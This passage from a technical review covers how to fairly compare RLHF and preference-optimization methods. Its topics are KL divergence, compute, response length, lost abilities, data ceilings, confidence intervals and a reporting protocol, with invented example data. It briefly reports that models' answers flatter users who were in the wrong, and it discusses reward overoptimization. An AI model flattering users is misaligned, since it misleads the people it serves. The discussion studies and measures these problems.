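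Comparing methods by compute is more practical because it shows what a developer gets for a fixed compute budget, and it can easily reverse a ranking based on KL. Best-of-n needs no policy training, but it generates n responses every time someone uses the model, and each additional nat of KL multiplies n by about 2.7. PPO uses most of its extra compute once, during training. Suppose that training takes as much compute as sampling 10 million responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses for each answer, so it uses more extra compute than PPO after about 670,000 answers. Best-of-n looks more efficient on a KL plot, but it uses less compute only below that number.

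Using compute as the axis also requires deciding what to count. Reward model training, failed runs and the search over settings can each use more compute than the final run, and counting them differently will produce different curves from the same experiment.

### Other divergences

KL(π‖p) is one of several ways to measure how far apart two distributions are. As noted in the first section, it penalizes a policy only lightly for dropping responses. The reversed divergence, KL(p‖π), averages over the reference policy's responses and penalizes dropping them heavily. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of responses, and it can't exceed 1. For best-of-n, all three can be computed from the density n·u^(n−1).

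| n | KL(π‖p), nats | KL(p‖π), nats | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 0.99 |

The reversed divergence grows so fast because best-of-n almost never returns low-scoring responses. With normally distributed rewards, the exact solution that gains the same 1.77 standard deviations as best-of-16 is 1.56 nats from the reference policy in either direction. Best-of-16 is almost as close on the usual axis, at 1.84 nats, but it is 12.2 nats away on the reversed axis.

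The better direction of KL divergence depends on what the developer is worried about. KL(π‖p) is large when a model writes things that the reference policy would rarely write, which is where reward models tend to be unreliable. KL(p‖π) is large when a model has stopped writing things that the reference policy often wrote, so it suits a developer who cares about variety. Total variation is easy to interpret, but it can't separate policies whose distances from the reference are all close to 1, its maximum.

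The advantage of the usual direction is that the objective shared by PPO and DPO penalizes it. An experiment that plotted only the reversed divergence would compare methods on a quantity their objective doesn't penalize. But the reversed divergence is easy to add as a second measurement, since it only requires scoring responses from the reference policy under both models, and the same responses work for every checkpoint.

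### Response length

Length is a natural axis for chat models because human and automatic judges tend to favor long answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues used it as their main basis for comparison in *ODIN* (2024), which introduces a reward model of the same name.

An ordinary reward model learns to prefer longer responses from its data. In ODIN's test set, the preferred response was the longer one in 66% of pairs. The baseline reward model picked the preferred response 86.8% of the time when it was longer but only 39.3% of the time when it was shorter, which is worse than guessing. ODIN's reward model has two output heads whose sum predicts the human preference. Training pushes one head to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and only the uncorrelated head is used to train the policy. Overall accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for the baseline, and the correlation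 between reward and length was almost zero.

To test whether this produced better policies, the team started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens. They trained the reward models on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by people. They then optimized the policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. The score was 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

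They then plotted score against average length over many settings and kept the upper envelope for each method. At 210 tokens and above, ODIN's envelope was always higher than the baseline's, with both algorithms. The search favored the baseline, whose runs also included reward clipping and a length penalty and used more compute in total. This makes ODIN's lead more convincing, just as a wide offline sweep made online training's lead more convincing.

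The choice of checkpoints is a weaker part of the design. Each run contributed three checkpoints: step 500, the last step (702), and the one with the highest reward on the evaluation set. The first two come late in training, and proxy reward usually peaks late too, so the plot shows little of how each run behaved earlier. The scores are also noisy. With 300 prompts, the standard error of a single score can be as large as 5.8 points, more than twice the 2.5-point gain the paper reports from one change to PPO's clipping.

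A small human study gave a similar result. Eight students compared ODIN policies with policies trained using a length penalty, both taken from the envelopes, at three matched lengths of about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They preferred ODIN at each length, and its advantage grew with length.

Bu and colleagues (2025) later re-implemented ODIN and found no advantage. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) compares their result with the original. Bu and colleagues trained ODIN on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions, and compared the resulting policy with an ordinary one at the same training step. ODIN won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, but its answers averaged 206 tokens, while the ordinary policy's averaged 261.

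If the judge favored longer answers, ODIN's near-tie with answers 55 tokens shorter could hide an advantage at equal length. At 206 tokens, ODIN was also just below the range in which the original study claimed a lead. A matched-length comparison might therefore have reproduced the first result. But it might not have, because the two studies used different preference data, and a method for removing length bias should help more when the data contain more of it. The two results are compatible but don't settle the question.

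A second re-implementation is even weaker evidence on this question. On a 3-billion-parameter model, ODIN had a length-corrected win rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary policy. But the model had scored 17.0% before reinforcement learning, so the ODIN run made it worse, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that the re-implementation may have failed.

Matching policies on length addresses only one of a judge's biases, the preference for long answers, and length is tied to other traits. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. Two policies with the same average length could still differ in how much they flatter the user. Correcting the score for length, instead of matching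 policies, doesn't fully remove the problem either. In a study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one model's length-corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

### Loss of earlier abilities

If KL matters because it is a proxy for lost abilities, measuring that loss directly would seem better. One could plot gold reward against the drop in accuracy on benchmarks that preference training doesn't target.

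The ODIN study suggests that differences in lost ability can be too small to rank the methods. Its policies, at lengths from 230 to 260 tokens, all stayed within 0.8 points of Vicuna on three such benchmarks, which covered hard reasoning tasks, reading comprehension and general multiple-choice questions. They improved by 1 to 2 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On an axis of lost ability, all these policies would be clustered near zero.

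The choice of benchmark can also hide a loss. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO with a fixed KL coefficient of 0.02. They tested three strengths of length penalty, with four seeds for each. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 points of reward per 100 tokens.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
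| Free-form factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Mean confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a researcher who measured lost ability only with MMLU would have missed the large drop on TriviaQA. Runs without the length penalty kept the starting model's accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the loss, not reinforcement learning in general. Someone who looked only at length would have counted the penalized models as a success.

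Lamparth and colleagues argue from this, and from a survey of 30 published methods for reducing reward-model bias, that suppressing one unwanted trait can push the policy toward another. They recommend measuring several traits on the trained policy's own responses, including at least length, confidence and flattery. It also helps to use more than one measure for the horizontal axis of a frontier plot, because KL and ability tests can each catch problems that the other misses. Ability tests detect only the losses that someone thought to test for, while KL registers any change on the prompts it covers but weights it by probability rather than importance.

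### The same KL with different amounts of data

Even a perfect distance measure wouldn't make two frontiers comparable if one method had learned from more preference data. Aouad and colleagues explain why in their September 2026 paper. Their law for the attainable gain, √min(log M, K), which we discussed earlier with target KLs, combines two separate limits, one set by the number of preference comparisons, M, and the other by the KL budget, K.

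The KL ceiling follows from the assumption that gold rewards are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, no policy within K nats of the reference policy can gain more than σ√(2K). The maximum gain is therefore 2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats.

The data put a ceiling on the average reward gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about the reward of a response that appears in no comparison, so choosing it gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best response it has information about, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. If a share p of the responses is relevant to a given prompt, the ceiling is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

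Both ceilings apply, so the lower one limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to it. If the M comparisons cover every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, they determine the complete ranking of that set, and a policy can pick the best response that its KL budget allows. When K and the amount of relevant data are both large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling.

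Frontiers are therefore comparable only when the methods had the same preference data. Suppose we run one method twice, first on 600 comparisons and then on 300,000. At a small K, KL sets the same ceiling for both runs. At a larger K, the run with less data reaches its data ceiling, while the other can still improve. In the most generous case, where every response is relevant to every prompt, the data ceilings are 3.8 and 5.2 standard deviations. On a plot that doesn't show the number of comparisons, the run with more data would look like a better method.

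The amount of data doesn't have to match exactly, because the ceiling depends on its logarithm. Going from 60,000 comparisons to 90,000 raises the ceiling by less than 2%. A tenfold difference is a concern, and so is a difference between small datasets. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

More passes over the same data don't count as more data. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model for four epochs instead of one, the gold reward after optimization didn't change, but one epoch on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Labels from a proxy don't count either. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling applies to any policy computed from the original comparisons, whatever the training method, so a proxy fitted to those comparisons can label millions of new pairs without raising the ceiling.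 By this measure, the online and offline runs compared earlier had equal data.

The experiments support the role of M better than the whole law. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets were also more varied. Their largest best-of-n search used 8,192 samples, which corresponds to 8.0 nats, while log M reached 12.6. The peak reward grew with M, but they didn't map where the limit switches from one ceiling to the other. With exact labels, √log M fit the two larger proxy models significantly better than log M did. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, log M fit the smallest proxy very slightly better.

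The theory also assumes that the pairs to compare are chosen before anything is known about their rewards. Iterated RLHF breaks this assumption because each round collects new labels on responses from a policy that has already improved. These labels could be more useful than the same number collected at the start. Matching the total number of gold labels is still the natural way to compare an iterated method with a single round of training, but any advantage may then come from the timing of the labels rather than from the loss or the algorithm.

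## What should a fair comparison report?

A fair comparison should report each method's gold reward at several KL levels, averaged over repeated training runs. It should also report an uncertainty interval for every difference between methods and the number of settings tried for each method. Researchers have proposed most of these elements separately. Only the repeated runs require much extra training, because the rest can reuse checkpoints and trial runs that the team already has.

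### Plotting reward against drift

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, objected to comparing methods after a fixed number of epochs. They called that number "quite arbitrary" because developers stop a run before the model drifts too far, not when training converges. They proposed a Pareto Frontier Graph, which shows the tradeoff between task reward and drift over all of a method's validation steps and needs no additional training. Reward is on the horizontal axis, so a developer can pick the reward they need and read off how far each method drifts to reach it.

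One experiment trained two translation models together, one from French to English and the other from English to German. Training rewarded only the final German, so the English in between could degrade. With a KL penalty, the German scored 33.2 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and the English scored 30.8. Continuing to train on the original translation task as well gave 32.2 for German and 35.2 for English. These final scores don't show which approach is better.

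Elastic Reset, the method Noukhovitch and colleagues propose, periodically replaces the policy with a running average of its recent weights, then resets that average to the initial model. It scored 32.9 and 36.3, and it had the least drift at every level of reward it reached.

The graph was more informative in a larger test, which trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions. Elastic Reset's final reward gain was 0.96, compared with 0.81 for PPO. But the graph showed that Elastic Reset matched PPO or did slightly worse at low reward, and did better only at high reward. A developer who needs a modest improvement would therefore have little reason to switch from PPO.

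Noukhovitch and colleagues ran five seeds on the two smaller tasks. For LLaMA, where a run took 20 hours on four A100 GPUs, the error bars come from scoring the final models with three reward models rather than from repeated training. The graphs also show the reward that training optimized instead of gold reward because, they note, no open benchmark with a gold reward model was available.

### Intervals from a few runs

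In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small groups of those runs to see how much a published score based on a few runs could vary by chance. Several published scores were far above or below the same algorithm's average.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends computing confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which needs no new runs. The bootstrap resamples the existing runs with replacement, separately for each game, and recomputes the average score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. The intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

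Preference optimization studies usually have a few runs on one or two tasks, which makes uncertainty harder to estimate because they can't pool results across many tasks. If scores are roughly normal, a bootstrap interval for the difference between two methods is about 42% narrower than a standard t-interval with three runs each, 24% narrower with five, and 11% narrower with ten. A t-interval is therefore safer for small experiments.

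Agarwal and colleagues also warn against comparing one method's highest score during training with another's final score. The algorithm CURL had seemed better than an older one, DER, but CURL's score was based on maximum scores. Under the same procedure, DER scored far higher than CURL.

For comparing preference optimization methods, the ordinary mean and a count of failed runs are more useful than the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores. Dropping them keeps a few extreme results from distorting the average, but it could also hide the fact that one run in five collapsed, which a developer needs to know.

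### Accounting for tuning

In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the best score a method can be expected to reach after a given number of trials. Suppose a team tries n random settings and sorts the scores from v₁ (lowest) to vₙ (highest). The expected best score after k trials is approximately

Σ vᵢ · [(i/n)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/n)ᵏ].

The bracket is the estimated probability that vᵢ is the highest of k random draws. For five trials scoring 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6, the expected best score is 1.32 after one trial and 1.44 after two. The calculation uses only trials the team has already run.

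The resulting curve can show that which method is better depends on the tuning budget. In one experiment, logistic regression beat a neural network when each had fewer than 10 tuning trials, but the neural network won when both had more. Readers usually can't check for this. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but no more than 10% reported the ranges they had searched.

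*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) found that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, which wastes a draw. In the small example, averaging the better score over all ten pairs of different trials gives 1.47 instead of 1.44. An unbiased estimate isn't always the best choice, since it may vary more from sample to sample. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues later compared three estimators on bias, variance and total error in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable’s Maximum*.

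Sampling error is a bigger problem than bias. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials. The samples disagreed about whether one classifier ever beat the other. The paper gives a way to draw confidence bands that cover the whole tuning curve at once, and suggests a rule for reading them:

- The evidence is weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve.
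- It is fair if each band excludes the other method's curve.
- It is strong if the bands don't overlap.

The condition has to hold over a substantial part of the curve. In their example, 48 trials per method were enough for strong evidence. Running 48 trials takes 16 GPU-hours at 20 minutes per run, as in Li's small DPO experiment, and 3,840 GPU-hours at 80 GPU-hours per run, as in the LLaMA runs.

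These proposals don't measure KL divergence, but it is easy to add. If each trial's score is its gold reward at KL 10, the same formula gives the expected height of the frontier at KL 10 after k trials. The formula requires trials drawn at random from a stated range, so it doesn't strictly apply to the grid searches that Spangher and colleagues and many other preference optimization studies use.

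### An estimated ceiling

The comparisons so far show which method is better but not how good either one is. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, estimate the ideal frontier from the reference policy's own responses. Take n responses to a prompt, score them, and give response i the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σ exp(rⱼ/β).

These weights approximate the exact solution described in the first section. The estimated reward is Σ wᵢrᵢ, and the KL formula simplifies to Σ wᵢ log(n·wᵢ). Repeating the calculation at many values of β and averaging over prompts traces the ideal curve before anyone trains a model.

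The experiments used 10,000 responses per prompt, for a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n came close to the ceiling at every KL tested. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even though the plot shows the best run from an extensive sweep of each.

Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because best-of-n and the reweighting both use the reward model's scores for the test prompt, while a trained policy has to do well on new prompts without those scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left DPO out because it has no explicit reward model, but the ceiling applies to any policy. A researcher could score DPO's responses with the same reward model and plot them too.

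The method covers only a limited KL range. Its KL estimate is largest when all the weight is on one response, where it equals log n, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 responses. The estimates are also reported to converge slowly when β is small, which is where KL is high. With 10,000 responses, the method therefore can't provide a ceiling for judging a PPO run at KL 20.

They plotted the reward that the methods optimized, but their theory also covers a second reward, such as the gold reward when a method optimizes a proxy. Weighting the responses by proxy reward and averaging their gold rewards estimates the gold reward of an ideal policy trained on that proxy. If this estimate falls as KL divergence increases, the proxy is at fault, because even perfect optimization would lower gold reward. If it keeps rising while a trained policy's gold reward falls, the training method is worth examining.

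### A protocol

The steps below combine these proposals. The numbers in them are suggestions for a team comparing two or three methods on a small model.

1. Use the same reference policy, preference data, prompts and gold evaluator for every method, and describe exactly how the evaluator scores a response. The details can decide the ranking. SimPO's 9-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter runs by Li came from counting an answer only in the required format. With more flexible answer extraction, the lead was less than 1 point.

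2. Split the evaluation prompts into two sets. Use one for every choice, including settings and checkpoints, and the other only for the reported scores. This keeps lucky scores from inflating the results.

3. Give every method the same number of trials, such as 24, drawn at random from published ranges. Include the method's own settings as well as β and the learning rate. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, extend the range and give every method the same number of extra trials. A method with many settings may still be at a disadvantage, which the expected-best curve will show.

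4. Before the first run, write down the KL levels to report, the length of training, and the rule for choosing a final checkpoint. Save the same number of checkpoints from each run. *ODIN*'s three per run are too few to locate a peak, and ten is a reasonable minimum. Since KL often grows with the square of the step count, checkpoints at equal step intervals give more detail at low KL, where reward changes fastest.

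5. Retrain each method's chosen setting with at least five new seeds, and don't count the tuning run as one of them. If a method uses a reward model, retrain that too. Confirm that different seeds really produce different models.

6. For each seed, estimate gold reward at the chosen KL levels by drawing a straight line between the nearest checkpoints. If a run scores 0.98 at KL 3.1 and 1.31 at KL 6.4, its estimated reward at KL 5 is 1.17. Don't extend a curve beyond its last checkpoint. If some runs never reach a level, report how many did.

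7. Report the mean difference between methods at each KL level, with an interval that accounts for both seeds and prompts. With ten or more seeds, resample the seeds within each method and then resample the prompts, using the same prompts for both methods. Recompute KL as well as reward each time. With fewer seeds, use a t-interval across seeds and add the prompt error to it.

8. Publish the gold score and log-ratio of every response, including those from failed runs. For five seeds, ten checkpoints and 2,000 prompts, this is only 200,000 numbers per method, and it lets other researchers repeat the comparison at different KL levels.

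If one setting doesn't cover the whole KL range, a team can choose two or three settings per method and run each with the same seeds. Each seed's curve is then the envelope of its runs, and the team uses the selection prompts to choose which run to include at each KL level.

A controlled comparison of small models can be cheap. Li's roughly 240 runs, which shared the same code for data, training and evaluation, cost about $705 in total at $3 per GPU-hour. Measuring KL and tuning each loss, as this protocol requires, would add to that cost.

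### A worked example

The next table contains invented data for two methods, C and D. Each cell gives gold reward for C and then D, interpolated to the KL level shown. The intervals are 95% t-intervals that treat all ten runs as independent.

| Seed | KL 2 | KL 5 | KL 10 | KL 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 1.30 / 1.29 | 1.52 / 1.58 | 1.41 / 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 1.24 / 1.31 | 1.43 / 1.61 | 1.22 / 1.83 |
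| 3 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 1.33 / 1.22 | 1.58 / 1.48 | 1.50 / 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 1.27 / 1.28 | 1.47 / 1.55 | 1.30 / 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 1.21 / 1.25 | 1.40 / 1.52 | 1.17 / 1.69 |
| Mean | 0.90 / 0.89 | 1.27 / 1.27 | 1.48 / 1.55 | 1.32 / 1.73 |
| D − C | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 95% interval | −0.06 to 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.57 |

The methods are nearly tied at KL 2 and KL 5, where the data rule out a difference much larger than 0.06 in either direction. At KL 10, D may be slightly better, but five seeds are too few to tell. D is clearly better at KL 20, even after correcting for testing four KL levels, which widens the interval to 0.18 to 0.63.

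These intervals don't include the error from the choice of prompts. If the gap between the two methods has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, sampling 2,000 prompts adds a standard error of 0.022. This would widen the interval by about 5% at KL 20 but by nearly half at KL 2, where results vary little across seeds.

A table with one score per method could have supported almost any conclusion from the same runs:

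| What the team reports | C | D | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores after one epoch, with C at KL 10 and D at KL 5 | 1.48 | 1.27 | C is 17% better |
| Scores at a target KL of 5 | 1.27 | 1.27 | Tie |
| Scores at the end of training, with both at KL 20 | 1.32 | 1.73 | D is 31% better |
| Scores at a target KL of 10, from seed 3 only | 1.58 | 1.48 | C is 7% better |

### Summarizing a curve

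Peak gold reward is the most useful single number for a developer with no limit on KL. In the example, C peaks at 1.48 and D at 1.73, a difference of 0.25 with an interval of 0.14 to 0.36. A report should also give the KL at each peak, because D needs at least twice as much divergence as C to reach its best score. D scores highest at the last KL level measured, so its true peak may be at a higher KL, and the report should list the KL at its peak as "20 or higher".

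The area under the curve summarizes performance over a range of KL values. Dividing it by the width of the range gives an average gold reward, which is easier to interpret. From KL 2 to KL 20, C averages 1.34 and D averages 1.48, so D leads by 0.14, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.24. From KL 2 to KL 10, D leads by only 0.02. A team that chose the range after seeing the curves could therefore change D's reported lead by a factor of seven.

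The KL scale used for averaging also affects the result. Averaging evenly over the square root of KL gives more weight to low KL values and reduces D's lead from 0.14 to 0.11. Either scale is reasonable, as long as the team chooses it in advance and averages only over the KL range that all the methods cover.

A simple measure of overoptimization is the drop from peak gold reward to gold reward at a fixed higher KL. At KL 20, C's gold reward is 0.16 below its peak, while D's has not dropped. Fixing the endpoint is important because the drop would otherwise depend on how long each run lasted. The peak should be reported too, since a method that never improves the model can also show no drop.

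### The checkpoint that users get

A fair comparison should report the chosen checkpoint as well as the whole curve, and mark that checkpoint on the plot for each seed. Users receive a single checkpoint, so choosing it is part of the method, and a high peak on the curve is of little use if nobody can find the checkpoint that reaches it.

The selection rule should use only information a developer would have. Suppose a team picks the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward, which for both methods is the last one, at KL 20. C then scores 1.32 and D scores 1.73. With a reliable evaluator, the team could have stopped C at its peak of 1.48, reducing D's lead from 0.41 to 0.25.

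Both results are correct, but they should be handled differently. D leads by 0.41 in total. C's poor stopping point accounts for 0.16 of that, which a better evaluator could fix without changing the training method. The remaining 0.25 comes from D's higher curve. A table with only the chosen checkpoints would show the total lead without separating these two parts.

### The cost of evaluating a whole curve

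Generating the responses needed to score every checkpoint is usually a small part of the total compute for PPO. At the batch size used in the sentiment experiment, evaluating 1,000 new responses every 100 steps would increase the number generated by about 1%. DPO generates no responses during training, so evaluation adds proportionally more to its compute.

KL can take less compute to measure than other kinds of drift. Noukhovitch and colleagues found it infeasible to compute perplexity at every epoch for LLaMA-7B, so during training they measured KL on sampled responses. Online methods with a KL penalty already calculate the log-ratios needed for this estimate. KL values from training are good enough to decide which checkpoints to examine, but the final plot should use held-out prompts.

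Scoring with the gold evaluator can take a large share of the compute. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, it took 18 of the 53 GPU-hours for each seed, for about 20 checkpoints with 2,000 prompts each. A team could first score every checkpoint on 200 prompts, then score the five checkpoints closest to the chosen KL levels and the peak on 2,000 fresh prompts. If scoring time is proportional to the number of responses, this would take 6.3 GPU-hours per seed instead of 18.

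The compute for repeated training is harder to reduce. Each method needs 29 runs (24 trials plus five seeds), which take about 10 GPU-hours at 20 minutes per run but more than 1,500 at 53 hours per run.

### A version for a few runs

A team with a small budget can use seven runs per method, four for tuning and three for new seeds. The four tuning runs should mainly vary the learning rate, because β often just moves a run along the same curve. A fairly weak penalty lets one run pass through both low and high KL levels. If a method's main contribution is a new form of regularization, some of its tuning runs should vary the regularization setting, and the baseline should get the same number of runs.

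Three KL levels and six checkpoints per run are enough for this version, which can detect large differences but can't measure them precisely. With only the first three seeds in the invented example, D's lead at KL 20 is 0.37, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.66. At KL 10, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.21, so the team should say it couldn't tell which method was better, not that the methods were equal.

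A team with only one run per method should plot both trajectories and rank the methods only if the gap between them is far larger than the variation between seeds in similar experiments. It can also add a best-of-n curve and an estimated reward ceiling at low KL, since neither requires training another policy.
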